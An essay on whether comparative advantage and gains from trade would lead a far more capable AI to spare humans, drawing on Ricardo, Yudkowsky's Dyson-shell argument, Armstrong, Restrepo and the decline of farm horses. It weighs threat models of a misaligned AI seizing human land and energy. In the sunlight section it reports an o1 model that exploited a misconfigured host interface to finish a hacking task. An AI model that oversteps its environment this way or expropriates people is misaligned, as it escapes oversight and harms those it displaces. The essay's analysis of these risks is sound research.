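# When gains from trade protect a weaker party, and when a dominant agent does not bother to deal with it

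## Comparative advantage and the claim that trade protects the weak

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo set it out in 1817 with an example about England and Portugal trading cloth and wine, and economists still use it mainly to explain why countries trade. Since at least 2008, people have also used it in arguments about artificial intelligence. If a rich country gains by trading with a less productive one, then perhaps a machine that outdoes humans at every task would also gain by trading with them. Some people conclude that humans will keep their jobs. Others go further and conclude that a far more capable AI would have a reason to leave humans alive and let them keep their property. Critics accept the economics but deny that it supports either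 conclusion, especially the second.

### What the theorem proves

A party has an absolute advantage in a good when it can produce that good with fewer resources than the other party needs. A May 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire who is faster than the apprentice at every job around the loom. The apprentice still winds all the bobbins, because each hour the master spent winding would take away an hour of the master's faster weaving. This works only if the master's lead is larger at weaving than at winding. A master exactly twice as fast at both would gain nothing from the arrangement. A party's opportunity cost is the amount of one good it gives up to make a unit of another, and the party with the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage in the good being made. The gains from trade are how much more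 the two parties have together after specialising and exchanging than they would have if each were left alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known critic of the inference from trade to safety, gives a numerical example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 6 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 26 hours and Sylvania works 10 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 50 hours. With trade, Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

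| | Hours alone | Output when trading | Hours when trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 60 buns, 15 hot dogs | 4 × 4 + 6 × 1.5 = 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 0 buns, 45 hot dogs | 10 × 4.5 = 45 |

Both countries still end up with 30 of each good, and both have worked less, even though Freedonia is better at making both. Both gain because their opportunity costs differ. Freedonia takes 0.6 hours to make a hot dog, and could have baked 2.25 buns in that time. Sylvania takes an hour, in which it could have baked only 1.5 buns. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, although it makes hot dogs more slowly. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both better off, and in the example they trade at 2.

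Suppose there are two parties and two goods, and each party needs *a* hours to make a unit of the first good and *b* hours to make a unit of the second, at any scale, where *a* and *b* may differ between the parties. A party's opportunity cost of a unit of the first good is *a*/*b* units of the second. If that ratio differs between the parties, at every price strictly between the two ratios they can exchange amounts that save both of them labour. If the ratios are equal, neither has anything to gain. Either way, trading can leave each at least as well off as being left alone.

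The size of the absolute advantage does not affect this result, which explains much of the theorem's appeal to people who think about superhuman machines. If Freedonia were a thousand times faster at making both goods, its opportunity cost of a hot dog would still be 2.25 buns. But its gain from trade would shrink along with its labour, from an hour saved to 3.6 seconds.

The theorem also doesn't determine the price, so it doesn't determine how the gains are divided. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage*, a reference entry, points out that a party with an absolute disadvantage may gain more from trade than its partner. Sylvania does, saving five hours while Freedonia saves one. But the theorem would also be satisfied if Sylvania had to hand over 18.75 hot dogs for its 30 buns, in which case it would save only an hour and a quarter and Freedonia would save three and a quarter hours.

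Ricardo saw that the result also depends on resources staying where they are. In his example, Portugal could make the wine with 80 men and the cloth with 90, while England needed 120 and 100. He remarked that it would be cheaper still to move England's capital and labour to Portugal and make both goods there, but he thought this did not happen because owners preferred to keep their capital at home. Brad DeLong's *"Comparative Advantage": The Advantage of the Comparatively Powerful* lists immobile capital among the assumptions of Ricardo's model. If capital can move, the case for leaving resources with the less productive party is much weaker.

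Comparative advantage does not depend on consent. The essay *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* treats it as a rule of optimisation that a single owner can use to decide which plots or workers should produce what. A slaveholder assigning tasks would use the same ratios as two free traders.

### What the inference to safety adds

The theorem sets trade against being left alone. Economists call what a party gets if it makes no deal its outside option, and between Freedonia and Sylvania the outside option is simply to go on making one's own lunch. Things are different for a dominant agent, meaning a party, or a group acting together, strong enough to take or destroy what the weaker party has at little risk to itself. Its outside option includes whatever it could get by taking. So there are at least four ways in which it might treat a weaker party:

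- **Trade:** the two exchange goods or services on terms that both accept.
- **Neglect:** the dominant agent goes about its business and the weaker party keeps what it had.
- **Incidental displacement:** the dominant agent harms the weaker party as a by-product of a project that was not aimed at it.
- **Expropriation:** the dominant agent deliberately takes what the weaker party has without its consent, its labour included.

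The theorem shows that trade is at least as good as neglect. It doesn't compare trade with expropriation, and it leaves out incidental displacement, because it assumes that each party keeps its own resources. Anyone who infers safety from the theorem is therefore also assuming that trade is better than expropriation, or that something else rules expropriation out.

Economists have also modeled cases in which nothing prevents the strong from taking from the weak. In the "jungle economy" of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (2007), power replaces voluntary exchange, and a stronger agent can seize a weaker one's goods at no cost to itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) adapts this model to a superintelligence. Some resources remain for humans if the AI wants less than the total stock, but none do if it wants everything, and human productivity makes no difference.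 *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a stronger, misaligned AI (one with aims at odds with those of humans) that chooses between trading and stealing. In this model, the AI takes only part of what humans produce, even when they cannot escape.

Humans might not be safe even if they could do something with their resources that the AI could not do as well. As a commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* pointed out, a superintelligence that can take whatever it wants could probably also force people to produce it. Their usefulness would then give it a reason to keep them alive, but hardly a reason to pay them.

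Yudkowsky argues that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. The table includes Sylvania's workers in both columns but leaves out the cost of feeding them. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the car arrived, as everything does, but for many of them the work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

This defeats one argument for safety, but it does not establish that a superintelligence would take everything. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, makes this point. Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, has argued that such systems might care a little about what happens to humans, and an error in someone else's economics does not affect his argument.

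### The argument over AI

The earliest uses of the argument concerned jobs. In October 2008 James Hughes, a sociologist who writes on technology, reported that Patri Friedman had dismissed Marshall Brain's conference talk on automation because it contained claims "trivially refuted by Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage". Martin Ford wrote *Comparative Advantage v. Machines* (2009) in answer to a blog at *The Economist* that had used the principle to dismiss his warning of lasting unemployment.

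By 2010 people were applying the argument to whether humans would survive advanced AI. On 29 October, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He disputed the claim, made by the Singularity Institute for AI, a group close to Yudkowsky, that an advanced AI built without a provably friendly design would probably not keep humans around. Trade came up in the comments on a post of the same name that linked to the essay on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One commenter argued that an AI that destroyed humanity would lose potentially infinite positive-sum games, meaning dealings from which everyone gains. Others compared humans to *E. coli* and asked why an AI should cooperate with creatures that could do nothing it could not do itself. Someone objected that a sufficiently clever AI should understand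 comparative advantage.

The answers in that thread contain most of the later debate. A commenter, Nesov, pointed out that the theorem compares trading with an inefficient agent to ignoring it, whereas an AI that could convert the agent into something more efficient would compare trading to converting. A defender of the theorem agreed that it would be irrelevant if such conversion were possible. Another answer raised transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, checking performance and enforcing the deal. An AI might use more resources asking slow-thinking humans to do a job and waiting for the result than doing the job itself.

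In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gives an example in which an AI gains from trading with a human but could gain more by taking the human's energy. The human needs 10,000 joules to make a hamburger and the same to make a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the human gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the human used to make one.

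Armstrong then supposes that the human can make a hundred videos a day and that the world lasts a single day. He concludes that the AI would try to seize the human's energy even if its chance of success were one in 50,000. This seems to overstate his case. Success would bring the AI 50,000 videos, but a day's trade would have saved it 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, and a failed attempt presumably forfeits that saving. The AI therefore breaks even at a one in 1,000 chance of success. His point still holds, because a threshold that low gives the human little protection, and it falls further as the AI becomes more efficient.

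Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade if guarantees against seizure are already in place, but that it adds no security without them. He also explains why relations between countries are a poor guide to this case. Hardly any nation has an absolute advantage in everything, let alone one as extreme as the AI's. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader cannot easily use. Wars also damage the attacker, and its elites and voters have to go along with them.

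The dispute resumed in late 2025 over a small web tool that Seb Krier had built to illustrate comparative advantage. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, introduce him as policy lead for AGI (artificial general intelligence) at Google DeepMind. The tool divides work between humans and AIs to maximize their combined output, and it still gives humans some tasks however much better the AIs are at all of them. Simon Lermen criticized it on LessWrong for appearing to support the idea that trade would keep humans safe through the arrival of superintelligence. He argued that the same reasoning would imply that humans trade with ants, which they do not. He also objected that the tool holds the number of AIs fixed, when in reality their owners can start up more.

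Krier had been more careful than this suggests. According to Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Krier acknowledged under his own post that comparative advantage is not enough to ensure human flourishing and that people must rely on other mechanisms. Lermen recorded that Krier had told him much the same. Dillon thought Lermen was arguing against a position nobody held. That may be true of that exchange, but at least one commenter in 2010 had come close to holding it.

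Lermen replied to Dillon that the theorem does not meaningfully apply, because the AI could get more by using for itself whatever it would pay a human. Dillon answered that in theory the theorem almost always applies, but that this doesn't matter because human wages can still fall to zero. The theorem shows who should do which task but does not determine what anyone earns. Dillon too mentions horses, whose numbers have fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe. He seems to be right about wages, and his point is compatible with Krier's tool. But he expressly set aside the possibility of an AI that kills everybody, so nobody in the exchange defended the larger inference from trade to safety.

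The claim about jobs still has defenders. In a podcast episode in the summer of 2026, the Harvard economist David Deming argued that people will still have work even if machines are better than them "at literally everything". The essay at Econlib makes a more cautious case. It cites a model by Restrepo (2025) in which wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills, and its optimism depends on computing power staying scarce.

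For trade to keep a weaker party safe, a good deal has to be true besides the theorem:

1. The dominant agent notices the weaker party as a possible partner, and does so before its other projects have destroyed what that party lives on.
2. Each side understands the other's wants, abilities and promises well enough to deal with it, and the weaker party can deliver what it promises.
3. The dominant agent's gain from the deal exceeds its transaction costs, including any part that it must pay however small the trade is.
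4. That net gain also exceeds what the dominant agent could get from the weaker party's land, energy and materials, less the cost of taking them. Failing this, something other than profit, such as law, conscience or the prospect of resistance, has to hold it back.
5. The price leaves the weaker party enough to live on.

If the first condition fails, the likely danger is incidental displacement. If the second or third fails, the best outcome is neglect, which is tolerable only while nobody wants the land. If the fourth fails, the dominant agent gains more from expropriation than from trade. The fifth can fail even while trade is voluntary.

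## What happens when the weaker party's resources are worth more than its trade

In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal each have land, tools and workers before they start trading, and they still have them if they never agree on a price. Economists call what a party starts with its endowment. The theorem assumes that each party keeps its endowment, including its land, its body and its livelihood, whether or not it trades, so at worst the weaker party is left as it was before.

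Chapter 7 of Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) explains the importance of one part of this assumption, that capital does not move easily between countries. Within a country, capital moves quickly to wherever it earns most. If profits were higher in Yorkshire than in London, London's capital would go to Yorkshire. That is why the produce of 100 Englishmen cannot exchange for the produce of 80 other Englishmen, though it can exchange for the produce of 80 Portuguese. If capital moved as easily between countries, English capital would go to Portugal, and England would lose the industry in which it had a comparative advantage. Ricardo thought owners kept their capital at home because they feared for property outside their immediate control and disliked a strange government and new laws. He added that he would be sorry to see these feelings weaken.

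In this example, the English capitalists would still own their capital in Portugal and would earn more from it. Similarly, a landowner who rents a field to a better farmer may live comfortably without working. When resources move to a more productive user, how the original owner fares depends on whether the user has to pay for them, and a dominant agent may not have to.

### Trading, leaving alone and taking

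Let T be what the dominant agent gains from trading with the weaker party, minus the cost of dealing with it. Let R be what the weaker party's land, energy and materials are worth to the dominant agent, and C the cost of taking them, including resistance, damage and any punishment. Taking them brings R − C, and leaving the weaker party alone brings zero. T, R and C must cover the same period, because trade and land both bring gains every year. An agent that cares only about its own gain picks the largest of T, zero and R − C.

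| R − C | T | What the agent does | What it would do if trade were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | trades | leaves the weaker party alone |
| 5 | 8 | trades | takes |
| 5 | 3 | takes | takes |

Trade protects the weaker party only when R − C is above zero but below T, as in the middle row. There, R − C is 5 and T is 8, so the agent would lose 3 by taking instead of trading, but it would take if it couldn't trade. When T is only 3, the agent gives up the trade because it gets 2 more by taking. In the top row, the weaker party gains from trading but would be safe without it.

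The weaker party can change these numbers by accepting a worse price. Suppose that T is 3 and that the weaker party gains 4 from the same trade. If it hands over slightly more than 2 of that gain, trading becomes more attractive than taking. This is close to paying tribute, and it works only if the weaker party can live on what remains.

A harder problem is that the agent might take the land and go on buying from the people who used to live there. If it could still gain 4 from trade afterwards, taking the land would bring 5 + 4 = 9, which beats the 8 it would get from trade alone. However large T is, the weaker party is safe only if the seizure would destroy more trade than the land is worth.

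We should also expect R to exceed T when one party is better at everything. Suppose the dominant agent can turn a given stock of land, energy and materials into more of every good than the weaker party can, even allowing for the extra machinery it would need. Then R is greater than the value of everything the weaker party makes. T is only part of that value, because the weaker party keeps some of its output and wants payment for the rest. Only C can then keep the agent from taking the resources. The size of the absolute advantage made no difference to whether Freedonia and Sylvania gained from trade, but it matters a great deal to whether R exceeds T. This doesn't show up in the hot dog example because labour is the only resource there, and Freedonia cannot turn Sylvanian hours into Freedonian ones. Armstrong's AI, by contrast, could use the energy a human needs to make one video to make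 500.

The exceptions are things the dominant agent cannot make at all, such as goods people value because a human made them. Such goods protect humans only if the dominant agent, or someone it has to please, values them too.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay applies this comparison to the Sun. He was answering the claim that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will have no use for Earth. He attributes this claim to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who favour developing AI as fast as possible. He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure of collectors that captures a star's whole output. To spare Earth, the superintelligence would have to leave a hole in the shell so that sunlight could reach the planet.

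The hole would be tiny. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius of about 6.4 million metres. A sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance *d*, about 150 billion metres, has an area of 4π*d*². The ratio is *r*²/4*d*², or about 4.5 ten-billionths. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he still doesn't send $77 to everyone who wants it. A sum of money is worth the same whether it comes from a large fortune or a small one, so the size of the solar system doesn't lower R.

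Yudkowsky compares humanity buying the sunlight through trade to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Arnault would agree only if he valued the cookie at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Here, R is $77, and C is probably close to nothing, because collectors in space could block the light without conquering Earth. Trade would save the sunlight only if T were more than $77, which means that humans would have to do more for the superintelligence with that light than it could do for itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could, and it is hard to see why they would.

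Humans would not need all of that light, though. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would power everyone's body. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or less than a twentieth of a cent on Arnault's scale. He uses the figure to show that an AI that cared about people would not need a large solar system to look after them. But it also means that humans would have to offer less in trade to be worth keeping alive, at least if someone could turn the power into food without much waste. The sunlight argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that Earth will stay as it is than to doubt that some humans will survive somewhere. Even then, the superintelligence would compare what people did for it with what it could do with 800 gigawatts.

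The argument also assumes that the superintelligence wants all the energy it can get. If it wanted only a few gigawatts, R would be zero. Yudkowsky answers that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a hacking exercise given to o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, in which the machine it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a badly configured interface on the host computer, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, which is quite different from wanting a star's whole output. The commercial argument seems stronger, because only one developer has to build an AI that keeps wanting more.

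### Replacement by a better partner

The cookie example shows that T depends on who else is selling. Even if the dominant agent values a good highly, it gains little from buying it from humans if it can get the same thing almost as cheaply elsewhere. The two-country example leaves this out because a country with one trading partner has no other source. An AI may be able to create another source by making more machines.

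Suppose R − C is 5 and T is 8, so trade protects the weaker party. Then the dominant agent invents a machine that makes the weaker party's goods at lower cost. T falls, say to 1, because the agent now has another source for those goods. R rises because the weaker party's land and energy could run more of these machines. If R − C is now 10, the agent has a strong motive to take everything, even though its aims haven't changed and the weaker party is no worse at its work.

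A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, an essay by the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, argues that if AIs were perfect substitutes for humans and needed fewer physical resources, it would make sense to dispose of the humans and spend the resources that had kept them alive on more AI labour. Another reader replied that top chess players still have jobs although engines play better and cost much less. Chess professionals make a living because other humans are interested in them. Their example shows that players can keep their careers after machines surpass them, but it offers little reassurance if the customer is a machine with no preference for human players.

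### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that comparative advantage failed to protect. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). By 1960 the country had about 3.1 million (Kilby 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*), a fall of 88%.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives a worked example of how this could happen. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough can give one of them to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If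 hauling pays ten cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth a dollar a day. If its keep costs $1.20 a day, T is negative and the farmer is better off without the horse, even though it still has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

Horses took a lot of land and labour to keep. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a mature farm horse needed the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915, feed for the country's horses and mules took 93 million acres. By 1960 it took 5 million, and farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people. Horses also had about 80 million acres of pasture in 1910, much of which later went to cattle. Farmers spent 760 million fewer hours looking after draft animals in 1944 than they had around 1920.

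People found better uses for the resources that horses consumed, but competition for oats alone doesn't explain the horses' decline. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that the important costs were urban land for stables and the human time that horses required.

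Most of the horses that left farms were not slaughtered, at least at first. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a US Department of Agriculture report, compares slaughter in federally inspected plants with the yearly fall in numbers on farms. In 1940 the farm population fell by 314,000 and these plants killed 18,700 animals, equal to 6% of the fall. In 1956 they killed 185,000, equal to 49%. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor. The population later recovered as people took to keeping horses for pleasure, and an industry survey counted 9.2 million in 2003. Those horses live well enough, but they depend more on their owners' affection than on the value of their work.

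The largest difference between horses and humans is that horses were property. A horse had no land or savings and could not refuse a bad bargain. Its owner collected everything it earned and decided whether to breed another. The three acres that fed it already belonged to the farmer, so nobody had to seize them. Being left alone, the worst case in the theorem, was hardly possible for an animal that depended on someone else's hay. The analogy therefore fits a person who has only labour to sell better than it fits one who owns a farm. But the fact that humans own things does not answer the safety argument, because the question is whether a dominant agent would respect their ownership.

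Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three other reasons why humans should do better than horses did. The first is that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, while AIs are not perfect substitutes for people. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes when one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. Tabarrok thinks engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything. But if an AI is worth 1,000 software engineers and only two economists, it isn't a perfect substitute, and humans can specialise in economics.

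The farm records don't fit this well, because horses kept a comparative advantage in the lighter jobs for decades and their numbers still fell. Early tractors could plough but could not cultivate a field of growing crops, and the first general-purpose model that could came out in 1924. In 1956, according to Csorba, horses and mules still pulled the machines on about 12% of the land sown with corn and cotton planters, but on only about 2% of the land sown with grain drills.

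Tabarrok's second reason is that humans, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital to become more productive. But horses did benefit from some technology. A horse towing a barge on a canal could move 50 times the weight it could pull in a cart. Railways destroyed the long-distance coaches but created so much local haulage that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An observer in 1900 could have cited a long record of failed predictions that machines would replace the horse. Tabarrok is right that there is a difference, since humans are far more adaptable. Still, the history of the horse shows that a long run of successful adjustment is weak evidence about what will happen when a general substitute arrives.

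His remaining reason, the strongest of the three, is that humans will own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things that humans make. This argument depends on who owns the AIs and has nothing to do with comparative advantage.

### Wages below subsistence

One claim about humans and advanced AI is that a person's labour may earn less than it costs to stay alive. Another is that the dominant agent removes the person, by taking what that person lives on or by some more direct means. Either can be true without the other. A pensioner earns no wage and lives on savings or a state pension. A farmer may make a good living from land and still lose it because someone stronger wants it for something else. Smith, Tabarrok and the economist Pascual Restrepo all write about wages, and their arguments deserve an answer on that subject before anyone uses them to settle whether the dominant agent would remove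 people.

Smith accepts that AI may become better than humans at everything, but argues that compute (computing power) will always be limited and that humans do not use any. In his example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. But if compute becomes so plentiful that the next unit has no other use worth $800 or more, giving the appointment to the AI produces more value, even if the human doctor then does nothing.

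Smith replies that more AI makes the world richer and increases demand for AI. He therefore thinks the value of AI's best alternative use will keep rising without limit, and that people will pay well for human services.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models this question formally. In the model, the economy consists of many kinds of work, each of which people or computers can do. AGI arrives when computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and the supply of compute then grows without limit. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands or its price soars. Bottlenecks probably include energy production but not arts and crafts. Eventually AI does at least part of all bottleneck work, while humans alone may do some of the inessential work.

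This seems to contradict Ricardo's principle, which appears to imply that humans and AIs should each specialise. Restrepo explains that if only humans did some bottleneck task, their fixed numbers would limit everything else. He adds that Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine the price.

In the long run, workers who do the same tasks as AI earn the value of the compute they save. If replicating an hour of someone's work takes 10 units of compute worth $3 each, the wage is $30 an hour. People whose work AI does not do earn less than it would cost to replicate that work, since at a higher wage automating it would be cheaper. Wages stay positive, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at up to 10^18 operations a second and cites an estimate that the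 world's computers could eventually reach 10^54. Ten billion brains would then have about one part in 10^26 of the total computing power.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would make as much as they did before AGI. This assumes constant returns to scale, so that a smaller copy of the economy is just as productive per person. No rearrangement can raise output in a competitive economy, so these workers must already earn at least that much outside the zone. This is a serious answer to the claim that cheap AI must drive wages to nothing, but it covers only total wages. Particular workers may still lose badly when AI learns the last task they could do.

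In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute eventually settles at a constant, and so do wages, rather than rising forever as Smith argues. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research as well, each unit of compute produces more and more, and the same wage formula implies that wages keep rising. Smith may therefore be right about rising pay, but the cause would be continuing technical progress. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gets a better result for labour's share, which settles above zero, by assuming that some essential physical tasks remain extremely costly or impossible to automate.

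High wages would not make workers safe, however. An employer who pays a worker $30 for a task that $30 of compute could do loses nothing if the worker disappears. Where AI does every kind of work, the workers in Restrepo's long run receive the whole gain from trade and the owners of compute receive none of it. T is then zero, and a dominant agent would prefer taking to trading whenever R − C is positive. Benzell and Fradkin suggest in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that Restrepo's paper might be read as a formal version of the argument that an AGI would keep humans around because it has better things to do than their work. On that reading, the AGI in the model has hardly any reason to keep them. Restrepo himself makes no claim about safety, and he assumes competitive markets, in which nobody takes anything.

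The argument about the zone without AGI also assumes a fixed endowment, because it depends on people always being able to leave and live as they did before. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone then has to compete with the AGI economy for them. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and the returns to land together would still rise, and people would be no worse off because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That might not hold for a worker who owned no land. For everyone else, the argument is sound as long as owners can keep what they own or charge for its use.

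Smith's own caveat is about the same resources. Compute limits only AI, but humans also need energy, so if AI's owners could keep turning more energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. He compares this to the cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s, when markets sent local resources to rich people far away. He doubts this will happen, because chip factories also limit the supply of compute and their cost has doubled about every four years. When he reposted the essay two years later, he put the caveat first. He wrote that the economic danger is that AI will use up the land and energy, and he called for laws to prevent it.

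The reason compute stays scarce therefore matters a good deal. If chip factories are the limit, humans can keep well-paid work without giving up anything that AI needs. The Econlib essay relies partly on a different limit, arguing that the need for land, capital and electricity will keep compute scarce relative to human labour. That scarcity may hold wages up for a while, but it also makes the land and electricity that humans use more valuable to whoever runs the machines. Smith expects governments to step in before people starve. He thinks it unlikely that a few AI owners with robot armies could overthrow those governments, and he notes that his whole argument assumes that humans own the AI.

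## The fixed cost of dealing with a small partner

The cost of dealing reduces T, the dominant agent's gain from trade, but the hot dog example leaves it out. Freedonia and Sylvania already know about each other, and they spend no time agreeing on a price or delivering what they promised. Trade saves Freedonia an hour, so if arranging it took an hour and a half, Freedonia would do better not to trade.

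Sylvania could offer better terms to keep Freedonia trading, up to 20 hot dogs for the 30 buns. At that point Sylvania works the same 50 hours as it would alone, and Freedonia saves 4 hours. If the arrangements take Freedonia more than 4 hours, no terms make the exchange worthwhile for both. If Freedonia were a thousand times faster at making both goods, the limit would be 14.4 seconds. The theorem can ignore the size of the absolute advantage because it assumes that dealing takes no time or other resources.

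### What it costs to make a deal

*The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988), by the British economist Ronald Coase, reprints the two essays that brought transaction costs into economics. In the 1937 essay, Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using a market is costly, because people have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow an employer's directions within certain limits. In the 1960 essay, he gave a fuller list of what a market transaction requires: finding someone to deal with, telling people what one is offering, bargaining, drawing up the contract and inspecting the result.

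In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase argued that an exchange does not happen if it costs more to make than it would bring in, and that the extra output specialisation would have produced is then lost.

Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*, sorted the items on Coase's list by the stage of the deal at which they arise:

- **Search and information:** finding a partner and learning what it has to offer.
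- **Bargaining and decision:** settling the terms.
- **Policing and enforcement:** checking that the other side does what it promised, and making it do so if it doesn't.

Dahlman added that all of these costs come from a lack of information. Parties who knew everything about each other would not need to search, haggle or inspect. Legibility is how easily one party can understand another's wants, abilities and promises well enough to deal with it. Greater legibility therefore reduces the cost at every stage.

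How a cost varies with the size of the trade matters as much as its amount. Some economists model transaction costs as a fixed share of the goods that is lost in the exchange. Dahlman pointed out that such a cost works just like freight. It makes every unit less profitable, but if a thousand units are worth trading, so is one. By contrast, the parties pay a set-up cost in full however little they trade. Suppose each unit brings a buyer $5 after freight, and finding and vetting the seller costs $200. The buyer breaks even at 40 units, so a seller who can supply only 30 gets no business, even though the goods are as good as anyone's.

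A set-up cost therefore creates a threshold, and trade can start or stop abruptly when costs or quantities cross it. *An Infra-marginal Analysis of the Ricardian Model* (Chen, Yang and Sachs, 1999) describes similar jumps in a version of Ricardo's model. As transacting becomes more efficient, the two countries jump from no trade to partial specialisation and then to complete specialisation. With three countries, two may leave out a third that is inefficient at transacting.

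Failing to reach a deal can leave a party worse off than neglect would. In Dahlman's example, smoke from a steel mill dirties the linen of a nearby laundry. The laundry owner would pay for cleaner air, but if reaching and policing an agreement costs more than clean linen is worth, the owner puts up with the smoke. Dahlman argued that economists have no grounds for calling this outcome inefficient, since nobody has shown a cheaper way to prevent it. He may be right, but the laundry is still harmed. He also considered an owner who overestimates the cost of bargaining and so never tries. A dominant agent could make the same mistake about humans, because it has to use some resources even to find out whether dealing with them would be worthwhile.

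### Countries that do not trade with each other

International trade is a good place to look for such thresholds, because customs records make it possible to count the trades that did not happen. In 2003 the economist Marc Melitz published a model of why some firms export and others do not. Helpman, Melitz and Rubinstein (2008), in *Estimating Trade Flows*, used the same mechanism to explain why some countries export nothing at all to some others. It works as follows:

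1. Firms in the same country differ in how many inputs they need to make a unit of output.
2. A firm that sells at home pays only for production. To sell in a foreign country it also pays for transport, in proportion to what it ships, and a fixed cost of entering that market.
3. Each firm makes a distinct product and adds the same percentage to its costs. A more efficient firm therefore charges less, sells more and earns more before paying the fixed cost.
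4. A firm enters a foreign market only if those earnings cover the fixed cost. This sets a minimum efficiency for each destination, and the minimum is higher for a smaller or more distant market.
5. If even the most efficient firm falls short, the country exports nothing to that destination.

A firm that needs *a* inputs per unit makes a profit of *Ba*^(1−*ε*) − *F* in a foreign market. *F* is the fixed cost, *B* is larger for markets with more demand and cheaper transport, and *ε*, which is greater than one, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If *ε* is 4, a firm's earnings before the fixed cost are a quarter of its sales. Suppose *F* is $1 million and the best firm could sell $40 million in some country. It would earn $10 million before the fixed cost and $9 million after it. A firm that needs twice the inputs would sell an eighth as much and earn $1.25 million before the fixed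 cost, which is still enough to enter. A firm that needs three times the inputs would earn about $370,000 and would not enter. In a market a twentieth of the size, even the best firm would earn only $500,000 on sales of $2 million, so no firm would enter.

Helpman and colleagues found that about half the country pairs among 158 countries did not trade with each other. The share may be somewhat lower, because elsewhere in the paper they include pairs that traded in only one direction to reach "close to half". They also found that world trade grew by about 7.5% a year between 1970 and 1997 but that this growth did little to bring in new partners. Most of the increase was between countries that already traded in both directions in 1970. By the end of the period, these pairs traded on average about 35 times as much as the other pairs.

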